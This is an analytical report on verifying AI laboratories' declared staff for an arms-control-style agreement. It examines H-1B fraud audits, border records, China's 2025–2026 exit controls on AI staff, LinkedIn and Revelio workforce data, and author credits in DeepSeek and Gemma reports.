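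Sears (2008), in *Government Report*, reported fraud in 33 cases (13.4%) and technical violations in another 7.3%, for a total of 51 cases, or about one in five. With a sample this small, the true rate of fraud could plausibly have been from 9% to 18%. The cases included forged documents and shell companies that gave nonexistent addresses.

How the officials found the fraud matters more to a verifier than the rate. According to a press report reposted on a blog, *high rate of h 1b visa fraud* (2008), site visits uncovered 80% of the fraud and violations. If that is right, a review of the paperwork alone would have exposed about 10 of the 51 cases, and the agency would have put the problem at 4% of petitions instead of 21%. A verifier who compares a declaration with visa files without visiting any sites is doing the equivalent of that paperwork review.

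These figures probably overstate fraud at large AI companies. The Economic Policy Institute's *American Immigration Council is wrong about H-1B fraud rules* explains that USCIS used the results to choose which employers to question. The warning signs USCIS adopted pointed to small, recently founded firms with modest incomes. OpenAI doesn't fit that description, although an honest AI start-up with 20 staff might. USCIS also tightened its procedures after the assessment, according to AILA's *FOIA Lawsuit Uncovers H-1B Fraud and Compliance Assessment Documents* (2012).

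USCIS has since made site visits routine, but in 2017 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that the visits gave only minimal assurance that H-1B workers were complying with the rules. The agency does not appear to have published another random sample of H-1B petitions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate has fallen.

### Who is missing from visa files

Work permits cover only foreigners, and only until they become permanent residents. Good figures on the foreign-born share of staff at leading AI companies are scarce. According to an unverified list of 44 members of Meta's superintelligence team that circulated online in July 2025, half came from China and about three-quarters were immigrants. Later that year, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions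 in 2019 were still at American institutions.

People who stay that long tend to become permanent residents or citizens, and their employers then stop filing work petitions for them. If half of the 800 declared staff were foreign-born and half of those had settled, current work visa files could confirm at most 200 entries.

For a Chinese laboratory, China's own work permit files would confirm hardly any entries, since nearly all the staff are presumably Chinese citizens. Foreign files may confirm more. In a 2025 study of DeepSeek's talent, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on the company's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, but about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. If the 60 missing engineers had similar histories, the United States would have old files on about 15 of them.

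Such a file might contain a woman's fingerprints, her passport number, her field of study and, if she stayed on to work after graduating, her employer. It would show that she was capable of doing AI research in 2019 but not that she does it now, so it can only give the verifier a name to ask about. A laboratory could also avoid foreign files by hiring people who have never left the country, and DeepSeek evidently employs many of them.

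American visa data have also become harder to compare over time. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for 12 months. It generally doesn't apply to students who change status inside the United States. The payment gave employers a reason to hire foreign graduates of American universities, to use the O-1 for senior recruits from overseas, or to put those recruits in a foreign office. The last two choices take people out of the public files, so a fall in a laboratory's applications after that date doesn't show that it hired fewer foreigners.

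The lottery also changed in 2026 and now gives better odds to jobs at higher wage levels, with the top level counting four times as much as the bottom one. Employers used to have a reason to describe a job as junior, because they could then lawfully pay far below the median for the occupation, according to AI Analytics. Now many have a reason to describe it as senior, or to pick an occupation code with a lower wage scale so that the same salary reaches a higher level. *H-1B Wage Analytics* found that median pay offered in applications for the most senior jobs was about $15,000 higher during the lottery season, and attributes this to the new odds. But it guesses which applications were lottery-season ones from their dates, and those dates, January to March 2025, fall before the government proposed the change.

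### What border records contain

An international flight creates three kinds of record. The first is the border record. When an engineer flies from Shanghai to Tokyo, the Chinese immigration agency logs her exit and the Japanese one logs her arrival. Each entry mainly contains her passport details, with the time and place. The second, advance passenger information, contains her passport and flight details, which the airline sends to the government before she lands. The third, the passenger name record, is the airline's own booking file. It may include her telephone number, how she paid, which travel agent she used and who else is on the booking. The airline collects this information to sell a ticket, so nobody checks most of it.

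Governments differ in how well they log departures. The United States and Britain have no routine passport control for people leaving by air, and both rely heavily on data from airlines. In October 2025, the European Union began replacing passport stamps with a shared database that records when non-EU visitors on short stays enter and leave, and stores their fingerprints and facial images. Chinese citizens can obtain their own exit and entry records from the immigration agency, so an interviewer could ask a declared engineer to bring hers.

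None of these records normally includes an employer, but bookings can suggest one. If a laboratory sent 30 people to a conference on one corporate account and 26 of them are on the declaration, the verifier has four names to ask about. This would be one of the better ways to find undeclared staff from before an agreement began, but it requires access that verifiers don't have. EU law, for example, restricts the use of passenger name records to fighting terrorism and serious crime, so an agreement on AI would need its own legal basis for using them.

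Exit logs are more useful when compared with other countries' arrival logs. The declaring state could delete a trip from its own log before handing it over, but it can't delete another country's record of the arrival. If Japan recorded an engineer's arrival from China but the Chinese log shows no departure, either somebody altered the log or she travelled on another passport. A state can issue a genuine passport in a false name, but fingerprints and photographs make it risky for her to cross the same foreign border under both names.

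A halt in someone's foreign travel is much weaker evidence than a trip abroad. The person may have had a baby, lost interest in conferences or failed to get a visa. Suppose that 30% of researchers travel abroad in any one year, and that each year is independent of the last. The probability that a researcher stays home for three years running would then be 0.7³, or 34%. Among 5,000 researchers, about 1,700 would do so for ordinary reasons, and a team of 60 would be hard to pick out among them.

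The same arithmetic gives a different result if the verifier already has a group in mind. The chance that none of 60 such people travels in a given year is 0.7⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion. If a whole department stopped travelling in the same month, there must be a common cause, which could be a secret project, a cut in the travel budget or a government order.

### China's exit controls, 2025–2026

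An exit control requires a person to have state permission to leave the country. China has for years applied such controls to officials and to many people in sensitive jobs. Since 2025 it has reportedly extended them to AI staff at private companies, though it has published no rule doing so.

| Date | Measure | What is known from |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to leading AI staff not to visit the United States | Press reports |
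| March 2026 | Bans on leaving China for founders of Manus, an AI company | Press reports |
| May 2026 | Selected AI staff at private firms need approval for foreign travel | Unnamed sources |
| July 1, 2026 | Limits on technology exports cover sending technical staff abroad | Published rules |
| September 15, 2026 | Exit bans for breaches of technology export rules | Published rules |
| September 28, 2026 | Families of some AI and chip executives need approval | Unnamed sources |

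The exit controls began as advice in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, reportedly because of fears of data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. Around the same time, some AI engineers at private firms had to report their travel plans to the authorities, but usually did not have to wait for permission.

Government agencies then began telling founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before going abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg. The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report in May 2026 as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The sources said the agencies chose people by their importance to the country, not simply by rank or employer. They did not know how many people this affected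 or which jobs it covered. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. The Decoder and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, also covered the story, but both relied on Bloomberg, so they don't confirm it independently.

The background to the new travel rules was the case of Manus, a company that began in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Chinese authorities reportedly barred two of its founders from leaving the country during an investigation, and China then ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Bloomberg's sources thought the rules were not necessarily a response to Manus, but described preventing technology leaks as a main aim. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, suggested to Information Age that China also did not want to lose people to American companies, which were offering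 salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither motive involves hiding staff from a verifier, although the controls would also help with that.

The published rules are narrower than the reported practice. New regulations on outbound investment came into force in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, they extend the limits on technology exports to cover technology transferred when a company sends technical staff abroad or arranges training there.

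The State Council, China's cabinet, then issued Order No. 841, which took effect on September 15. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with an English translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments can stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Bans for some other offences last from six months to three years, but Article 4 sets no time limit for this one. Article 6 requires the department to give her its reasons in writing, unless that might affect national security or a criminal investigation, in which case she could learn of the ban at the airport.

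Lawyers disagree about how far Article 4 reaches. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, wrote in August 2026 that the article gives a clear legal basis for travel bans whenever national security may be at risk, even if no export rule has been broken. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argue that a ban requires both a violation and a danger, and that nobody can be barred from travelling solely because of their occupation or employer. The wording supports Song and Guan, since the clause begins with a citizen who has broken a rule.

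Critics worry more about who will interpret the rules than about the rules' wording. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without even the basic safeguards in the text. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was more cautious, saying in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only once there are cases. Chinese officials deny any general tightening, and the state newspaper Global Times presents the immigration agency's version in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

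If Song and Guan are right, Order No. 841 does not explain the approvals that Bloomberg described, because DeepSeek's engineers have presumably not all broken export rules. The approvals may rest on an older and broader power, Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012, which allows central departments to stop people whose departure might endanger national security or interests. The approvals may also work through employers. Song and Guan distinguish a ban that border officers enforce from an employer's own system of approvals and passport storage, and someone who ignores the employer's system has normally broken only an internal rule.

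On September 28 Bloomberg reported that China had extended its travel curbs to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips. Business Standard republished the article as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. The sources were again anonymous. Two of them knew of several people whom officials had already told about the rule, but it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone under restriction. The sources expected the government to add more people to its list over time.

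### The list behind the controls

A government that requires "important" people to get approval before leaving the country has to decide who those people are. If Bloomberg's account is accurate, some Chinese agency therefore has a list of the country's most valuable AI staff, which it made for its own purposes before any agreement required one.

Rules at Chinese universities and institutes show how such lists work in the public sector. Zhejiang Wanli University, which issued new rules in June 2026, registers its managers, everyone with the rank of associate professor or above, members of government talent programmes, and staff in posts with access to state secrets. People who leave such a post stay on the list for a set period. Registered staff must hand in their passports within 10 days of receiving them and seek approval for each private trip. They may not change the destination after approval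 or attend an academic conference during the trip.

The police also have these names. Under NingboTech University's 2021 rules, personnel offices regularly send the details of registered staff to the police exit and entry office and report any changes. The registration form asks for passport numbers and whether the person's spouse and children are all abroad. The university's list excludes foreigners and people whose personnel files are held elsewhere, so it may omit the 60 engineers if another organisation formally employs them. Under its 2019 rules, the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping also registers people who know industry secrets, and it generally refuses private travel to those with the highest level of access to state secrets.

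Xiamen University has a form on which returning travellers report whether an embassy telephoned them, whether a visa officer raised sensitive topics, and whether anyone searched their luggage. Its sample answers are for a fictional master's student who has no access to secrets and spent ten days on holiday in the United States.

Other governments keep similar lists. In 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Education adopted guidelines under which each unit must name the staff who handle state secrets. The ministry combines the names into a register, sends it to the immigration agency and informs the people on it. The register includes former staff because Taiwan's law requires them to get approval for foreign travel until three years after they leave the work. Americans with security clearances must report private foreign travel, usually in advance.

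A travel list would not match a declaration exactly. China's list reportedly includes chip executives and company founders, whom an agreement might not cover, and probably omits most junior engineers, even though an agreement might cover them. A verifier could still learn a lot from it. If the list had 150 names in AI and only 140 were among the 800 declared, the state would have to explain why ten people it considers too important to travel freely don't work on advanced AI. Because the agencies reportedly choose people by importance, a verifier could also use the list to find someone on another organisation's payroll.

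China is unlikely to hand over its list of people who need approval to travel, and a verifier can't cite a published rule when asking for it because none mentions such a list. The people on the list know that they need approval, and so, since September, do some of their relatives. An interviewer could therefore reconstruct some of the list without the state's help by asking each declared engineer whether she needs permission to travel and whom else she knows in the same position. Answering is dangerous, however, if the state is listening.

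### Travel records under exit control

The same controls make foreign records less useful for checking the declaration. A Japanese arrival log is valuable because China can't alter it, but China can now influence who appears in it by deciding who may leave. Suppose 240 of the 800 declared staff went abroad in 2025, but only 40 receive permission in 2027. Foreign governments could then confirm the identities of far fewer people, and those 40 would be people the state was willing to let foreigners meet.

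Older records are still somewhat useful, but they slowly go out of date. An adult's Chinese passport lasts ten years, so the passport listed in a 2019 visa file will have expired by 2029 at the latest. Fingerprints don't expire, but a verifier can use the ones on file only if the engineer is fingerprinted again.

As long as the controls apply to only some people, they can also reveal who is on the list. If a researcher who used to attend two American conferences a year stopped in May 2026 while her colleagues kept going, a foreign government may guess that she is on it. The guess becomes stronger if her husband and children stop travelling in September. A state could prevent this by restricting everyone in the field, but that would drive ambitious engineers abroad earlier in their careers, a risk Bloomberg mentions even under the present rules.

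Exit controls also affect interviews. An engineer is more likely to speak freely outside the country, but not if her family has to stay behind. In 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 addressed this by allowing weapons inspectors to interview Iraqis outside Iraq and to help their families travel with them. An agreement on AI could give everyone on the declaration the same right, but the 60 people left off it would still need the state's permission to leave.

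## Professional-network profiles and commercial workforce data

Many engineers publish their employer, job title, city and past jobs on LinkedIn, the largest professional network. A verifier can read these profiles without asking any government for access, and can search for everyone who names the laboratory as an employer. Profiles are therefore one of the few sources that could identify the 60 missing engineers by name. But engineers write their own profiles and usually nobody checks them, so they are more like the self-reported income in the Danish tax study than like the wages an employer reports.

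Several companies copy profiles in bulk, clean them, and sell them as workforce data, adding estimates to account for people without profiles. The estimates help economists count workers, but they don't correspond to particular people, so a verifier needs to keep them separate from the profiles.

### How a vendor turns profiles into data

Revelio Labs, an American vendor whose data economists often use, produces monthly statistics on American employment from more than 100 million profiles. Its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes how the company copies public profiles from LinkedIn and similar sites, then removes the ones that look fake. The warning signs include few connections for the person's seniority, an inactive account, missing dates, frequent job changes and numbers in the name. An engineer avoiding attention may well have a neglected account with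 few connections and no dates, so this filter could remove some of the people a verifier most wants to find.

Some people have two profiles. Checking every pair among 100 million profiles for duplicates would take about 5 quadrillion comparisons, so Revelio first groups profiles that share details such as name, education or work history. It then compares profiles only within each group and merges those whose similarity passes a threshold.

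The company also has to recognise that "BofA" and "Bank of America" are the same employer. It gives each company one identifier, based on names, web addresses and headquarters, and gets information about subsidiaries from corporate databases. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, tested Revelio's name matching when they linked its data to the corporate customers of GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. A human reviewer agreed with 83 of 100 randomly chosen matches, and in 16 of the others the algorithm had picked the wrong company. The researchers also added suffixes such as "Ltd." to 995 company names whose correct match they knew, and the algorithm found no match for 22.7% of them. Different transliterations of a name also caused failures. A verifier checking five laboratories can avoid most of these errors by finding each company's page by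 hand.

Revelio classifies jobs using the title, the description, the person's skills and career history, and descriptions written by colleagues with the same title. This helps with a bare title like "member of technical staff", but the classification then depends partly on other people's descriptions and the person's earlier jobs. A researcher who moved into sales and wrote nothing about it might still count as a researcher. Revelio reduces the effect of such errors by publishing only broad occupational groups, one of which combines AI researchers with web developers.

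The remaining steps correct the totals. People can be slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff, and Revelio copies each profile only from time to time, so its latest figures miss some job moves. It estimates how many by comparing old snapshots of a company's workforce with later ones, and adjusts the figures accordingly. It then weights each profile to account for workers who don't have one. In its example, if 90% of engineers in California have profiles, each profile counts as 1.1 workers, and if a quarter of nurses in Vermont have them, each counts as four. It also scales each company's total using outside figures, such as the headcount in the company's annual filing.

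These corrections suit a national total, but they cannot show that a named person works for a particular employer. If 748 of the laboratory's 1,150 employees have profiles, multiplying by about 1.54 gives the right total but does not identify the other 402. If Revelio took the multiplier from the company's own filing, comparing the corrected total with the company's accounts would not be an independent check, because both figures would rely on the company's own reporting.

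The national sample also leaves out military personnel, interns, freelancers and employers with fewer than five profiles. A verifier should therefore buy the uncorrected individual records and the date the vendor copied each profile.

### How well the data match other records

Revelio Labs says its data cover about 65% of the American workforce. It also reports the correlation between its monthly changes in employment and those in the official survey of employers, as 0.74 in one passage and 0.80 in another. By either figure, its data seem to follow the national trend fairly well.

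*Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, examines the period after the US government shut down on October 1, 2025, and stopped publishing employment data. For September, the payroll company ADP reported a loss of 32,000 jobs, while Revelio estimated a gain of 60,000. ADP counts only private payrolls and Revelio includes public employees, so the two were not measuring the same thing. The gap of 92,000 is under 0.1% of American employment, but an error that small for a whole country does not indicate how large the error is for one company.

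Raymond and Dillon provide better evidence on single companies. They studied 5,414 firms and, for the 19% that file annual reports with American regulators, compared Revelio's headcounts with the reported ones. The correlation was 0.756 for headcount and 0.576 for its yearly change, both in logarithms. Squaring these correlations implies that Revelio's data account for about 57% of the variation in headcount and 33% of the variation in growth. These figures may overstate Revelio's accuracy, because Revelio adjusts its data using headcounts from such filings.

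The researchers also compared the number of software engineers in Revelio's data with the number of GitHub licences each firm had bought, and found a correlation of 0.684. This comparison is more independent than their other one because GitHub's sales records don't depend on what employees write about themselves or on what the firm tells regulators. The records contain no job titles, but a verifier could use a similar count from a software supplier to check whether a laboratory has far more people writing code than the declaration implies.

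Berry, Maloney and Neumark (2024), in *The Missing Link*, examined whether LinkedIn could help lawyers spot discrimination at particular companies. They bought 112,280 profiles of current and former employees of seven organisations and estimated each person's sex, race and ethnicity from names and photographs. They compared the results for four of the organisations, chosen because they dominated their industry locally, with a government household survey. They also used companies' own diversity reports where available. They judged the estimates reasonably reliable overall, although the shares of women did not match the survey closely.

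A share can be accurate even when half the staff are missing, as long as the missing half resembles the rest. But a verifier also needs to know how many individuals it would find. Berry and colleagues note in a footnote that, in a lawsuit over women's pay at the software company Oracle, researchers could match about 55% of the employees in the company's records to LinkedIn profiles. At that rate, a verifier would find 440 of the 800 declared staff, and 33 of the 60 missing engineers if those engineers were as likely to use LinkedIn as everyone else. It would find no profile for 360 people who do work there, so a missing profile is hardly evidence against an entry on the list.

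Coverage outside North America and Europe is harder to judge. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeats Revelio's claim to cover about 76% of the labour force in Hong Kong and 83% in Singapore. Chen and colleagues checked that coverage stayed stable during their study, but not whether the level was right, and profiles of people who have since emigrated could inflate it. Hong Kong and Singapore are also international business centres where many people work in English. Raymond and Dillon considered Revelio's coverage elsewhere in Asia, and in Africa, the Middle East and Oceania, too thin or uneven for their purposes, and dropped 946 firms headquartered in those regions, including any in Hong Kong and Singapore.

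Records of the most recent job moves are the least complete everywhere, because many people who moved have not yet updated their profiles. Dates may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that Revelio uses a machine-learning model to infer when jobs began and ended. If the dataset shows that an engineer joined in March and the declaration gives May, the verifier should look at the original profile before asking the state to explain.

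### Deciding who works on AI

The simplest way to identify AI staff is by keyword search. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method on about 535 million of Revelio's employment records to trace how AI workers moved between firms from 2010 to 2022. It counted a job as AI-related if the title or description contained at least one term from a list. The method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it can count a salesperson who mentions machine learning and miss a researcher who gives her title as "member of technical staff" and leaves the description blank.

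Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there*, compared keywords with language models as ways to estimate how many people at IT consultancies could do machine-learning research. They wanted this estimate because such people might work on AI safety projects. They collected company names from personal contacts, web searches, a business database, and researchers' affiliations in papers and at conferences. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that seemed to offer machine-learning services. LinkedIn showed about 3.27 million employees at these firms.

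Their strict definition covered people who could, among other things, build and train a model like GPT-2 from scratch. Two reviewers independently rated 585 profiles from consultancies, AI companies and safety organisations, and 153 of the profiles met the definition. The team then tested keyword filters and language models on the same profiles.

| Method | Experts found, out of 153 | Others wrongly flagged, out of 432 |
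|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter, required and excluded words | 46 | 8 |
| Keyword filter, excluded words only | 63 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 109 | 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 111 | 57 |
| Statistical model combining several methods | about 121 | about 32 |

The better of these two keyword filters found only 41% of the experts. Both filters rejected any profile containing words such as "leader", "management" or "chief", which would exclude a chief scientist. The test probably overstated how well the keywords work, because the team had chosen them using 421 of the same 585 profiles.

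The combined model found 79% of the experts and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the non-experts. Applied to 3.27 million people, it would wrongly flag about 242,000. If there were about 1,100 experts among them, the model would find fewer than 900, so only about one flagged person in 270 would be an expert. Because a simple count of flagged people would be far too high, Schons and colleagues started with an assumed share of experts, ranging from 10% of staff at firms with under 100 people to 0.1% at those with over 10,000, and adjusted it using the flags.

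The team's central estimate was 1,121 experts, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The interval is wide partly because the language models assessed only about 250,000 profiles, and for many of the largest firms the team had little more than the number of hits from LinkedIn searches. The team also had to remove profiles that the language models had invented, so a verifier using this method should check every flagged name against the original data.

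The method did badly on AI companies. It estimated that Anthropic had nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees, and that Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, had none among 67. For both companies it used only keyword counts and an assumption designed for consultancies. Schons and colleagues acknowledge that the Anthropic figure is implausibly low and attribute it to applying that assumption to an AI company. Full profiles did not solve the problem at OpenAI. The three language models each flagged between 397 and 845 people there, but the final estimate was 96. OpenAI credited 470 people on GPT-5 alone.

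A verifier has an easier task, because it would search one laboratory instead of a whole industry. Suppose the state describes 350 employees as sales, legal and office staff, but 60 of them are really engineers. At the same error rates, the combined model would flag about 47 of the 60 engineers and 21 of the other 290 employees, so roughly seven in ten of the people flagged would be engineers. If only 55% of the staff had profiles, it would flag about 26 engineers and 12 others, which is still few enough to interview. This assumes that the engineers describe their work honestly in their profiles, and a state that wanted to hide them could tell them not to.

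### Chinese laboratories

LinkedIn closed its social network for mainland China in 2021, citing a harder operating environment and greater compliance demands. It replaced the network with a jobs app called InCareer, which it closed in August 2023. Engineers in China can still have profiles on the international site, but they have less reason to update them.

Chinese AI staff who have LinkedIn profiles are probably mostly those with foreign degrees, colleagues or ambitions. An engineer who has never studied or worked abroad, like many at DeepSeek, is absent from foreign visa files and is also less likely to have a LinkedIn profile. A verifier who finds no trace of her in either source has therefore learned less than if the two sources were independent.

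The consultancy study shows how incomplete the data can be. LinkedIn showed 428 employees at Megvii, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, but Megvii had reported more than 2,000 when it applied to list its shares in 2019. The language models each flagged between 34 and 107 of the company's employees as experts, while the final estimate, which used keyword counts instead, was seven experts.

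Chinese professionals have their own network, Maimai, which has claimed more than 100 million users. Members can confirm their employer with a work email address or a staff badge, so a confirmed Maimai profile is better evidence than an ordinary LinkedIn one. However, no published study appears to have compared Maimai profiles with a company's actual staff list. Users also have reason to be careful, since in 2021 the shopping company Pinduoduo identified and dismissed an engineer who had anonymously posted a photograph of an ambulance outside its offices. Maimai is a Chinese company, so the government could also order it to remove 60 profiles.

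Job advertisements are a partial substitute for professional-network profiles. Those on recruitment sites such as BOSS Zhipin usually show the employer, city, salary range and skills wanted. Employers have an incentive to describe the place and the work accurately, because inaccurate advertisements attract the wrong applicants. If the laboratory advertises for people to train large models in a city where the declaration lists nobody, the verifier has a good reason to ask about that city.

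Job advertisements are much less useful for counting people. Chen and colleagues linked postings in Hong Kong and Singapore to new employees in Revelio's data. For the average firm, they could match only about 25% of postings to a hire, and 21% to a hire within six months. Revelio marks a posting as closed whether the employer filled the job, withdrew the posting or let it expire. A laboratory can also staff a new team by transferring existing employees or using a recruiter who doesn't name the client, so an absence of advertisements is weak evidence that no team exists.

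### False, stale and vanished profiles

In October 2022 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the number of LinkedIn profiles listing Apple as the current employer had fallen from about 577,000 to 285,000 in a day, apparently because LinkedIn had removed many fake accounts. Even the lower number was well above the roughly 164,000 employees Apple reported. Since 2023 LinkedIn has let members at many companies confirm their employer, for instance with a work email address. Confirmation by email shows that the member once had access to that address, but she may have left the company since.

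Former employees who haven't updated their profiles are a more ordinary problem. If a verifier finds 40 people who name the laboratory as their employer but are not on the declaration, some will have left months ago. The verifier can ask the state when they left and check those dates against social insurance records or a new employer's records.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, discouraged employees from naming it on LinkedIn. Companies have good commercial reasons to do this, since competitors use LinkedIn to recruit. A state concealing a laboratory would give its engineers the same instruction, and their profiles would look the same as those of staff at such a company.

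A profile that disappears is ambiguous for similar reasons. The engineer may have deleted it to stop messages from recruiters, or made it private. LinkedIn may have suspended her account, or the vendor's filter may have started treating it as fake. Governments may also have information removed for reasons other than concealing a secret project. In 2018 Chinese institutions removed references to people recruited through the Thousand Talents programme, a state scheme to attract scientists from abroad, after American authorities began investigating participants. The institutions were probably trying to protect those people from prosecution.

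If sixty profiles from one department disappeared in the same month, individual choices would be a harder explanation to accept. The verifier should still check whether the profiles have gone from LinkedIn itself or only from one vendor's data. It should also check for similar losses in other departments and companies, because a purge like the one in 2022 affects many employers at once.

Old copies of profiles are the most valuable part of a vendor's data. If a vendor outside the declaring state copied an engineer's profile in 2024, deleting the profile in 2027 doesn't remove the copy. The verifier can get her name and former job from the copy and ask for her current payroll record. This works only for people who had a public profile, so the copies would help much more with an established team than with new graduates.

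### Prices, licences and lawsuits

Anyone can look up a few profiles for free, and LinkedIn's search tools for recruiters cost from roughly $170 a month. Bulk data cost more, and Berry and colleagues chose some of their seven organisations partly because larger ones would have exceeded their budget. Academics can often use Revelio's data through a research service run by the Wharton business school, but academic licences generally don't cover inspections for a government. Because private suppliers may change their methods, prices or terms of access without notice, as the Richmond Fed warns, an agreement meant to last for decades could not rely on a single vendor.

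LinkedIn's terms forbid automated copying, and it has repeatedly sued companies that do it. The best-known case began in 2017, when LinkedIn ordered hiQ Labs to stop copying public profiles, which hiQ used to predict who was likely to leave their job. A federal appeals court held in 2019, and again in 2022, that copying public profiles probably did not violate the main US anti-hacking law. But later in 2022 a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake accounts. In a settlement that December, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop copying profiles.

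In January 2025 LinkedIn sued Proxycurl, the company that had supplied the profiles for Berry and colleagues' study, alleging that Proxycurl used hundreds of thousands of fake accounts. Proxycurl closed that July, so nobody can now repeat the study with data from the same supplier. In October LinkedIn sued another company, ProAPIs, which it said charged customers up to $15,000 a month.

In January 2024 a federal judge ruled in favor of Bright Data, which supplied profiles for the consultancy study, finding that Meta's terms did not prohibit it from copying public pages while logged out. The ruling concerned Facebook and Instagram, not LinkedIn, but together with the hiQ case it suggests that American courts treat copying public pages more leniently than copying pages that require an account. Privacy law is a separate obstacle, particularly in Europe.

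These cases could also lead to the loss of older copies of profile data. The hiQ settlement required the company to destroy the profile data it had collected, and a similar order against a larger vendor could erase records of engineers who have since deleted their profiles. A government that expects to verify an agreement in 2030 would be wise to buy a copy now, if its own law allows it to keep one.

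## Research papers, model credits and patents

Research papers, the credits in a model's technical report and patent applications all link a person to an organisation on a particular date, though the verifier usually sees them some time later. A declaring state can stop them from being published, but they are hard to change afterwards because people may already have downloaded copies. A LinkedIn profile is easier to remove, since a laboratory can ask an engineer to delete hers.

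| Record | Names | Link to an employer | Date | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Authors | Affiliation printed with each name | Submission or publication | Days for a preprint, often months for a conference |
| Model report | Contributors | The developer | Release of the report | Length of the project |
| Patent application | Inventors | The applicant, often the employer | Filing | 18 months |

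(A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before other researchers have reviewed it.)

Papers, model credits and patents don't show that a person still works at the laboratory. Authors also choose which affiliation to list. A student on a summer placement may list the laboratory, while a professor who advises it two days a week may list only her university.

### Reading a model's credits

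DeepSeek's recent reports come unusually close to a staff list. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) marks anyone who has left the team with an asterisk, as does *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which came out a few months later. The table compares the research and engineering staff whose first names begin with A to H in the two reports.

| Research and engineering staff, A to H | People | Marked as having left |
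|---|---|---|
| In both reports | 44 | 2, both since the first report |
| Only in the V4 report | 6 | 5 |
| Only in the V4.1-Flash report | 39 | 1 |

Almost half of the 83 names in the second report (39) are new. DeepSeek may have been hiring quickly, or it may have started to credit people it used to leave out, such as interns. Either way, a verifier checking a September declaration against the earlier credits would not find those 39 people. The verifier would also want to ask about the one person who appears only in the first report and has no asterisk. That person may have left, changed roles or moved to a project that DeepSeek hasn't announced.

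Google also still publishes names. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, alphabetically among the other contributors. Laboratories may credit senior people for their position, and academics sometimes add a colleague as a courtesy, so a credit doesn't prove that someone did technical work. A missing credit is a more serious problem than an undeserved one, because the verifier can ask about a person who is listed but may overlook one who isn't.

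### What DeepSeek's papers reveal about its staff

Zegart and Johnston (2025) made the fullest attempt to study a laboratory's staff through its papers, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They started with the 223 people credited in five DeepSeek papers dated January 2024 to January 2025. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that builds a profile of every author, and reconstructed careers from the institutions in those profiles.

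| | People |
|---|---|
| Credited on the five papers | 223 |
| Included in the analysis | 211 |
| With at least one known institution | 201 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 |

Eleven people had no profile, and another ten had a profile without an institution. That leaves 202 of the 223, one more than the study's 201, but one of its charts counts 222 authors, which would explain the difference. The 111 who had not worked abroad are 55% of those whose careers the researchers could trace. The share of all 223 without work abroad would be 50% if everyone the researchers could not trace had worked abroad, and 60% if none had.

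In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, covering seven papers and 356 people. The share who had only ever been at Chinese institutions hardly changed, at 53.5% (145 of the 271 people with a known institution). But the number without one rose from 22 to 85, so the same calculation now gives a range of 41% to 65%.

Some of the profiles also look wrong. According to the first study, 15 of the authors had current American affiliations, including Boston Children's Hospital. The list of American institutions also includes ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. These two entries seem more likely to be cataloguing errors than places where DeepSeek engineers worked. OpenAlex may also have merged the papers of different people who share a name.

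Zegart and Johnston count DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. But Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, writes that Liang earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University. He could have worked in the United States later, but the moves would also appear if his profile included another man's papers.

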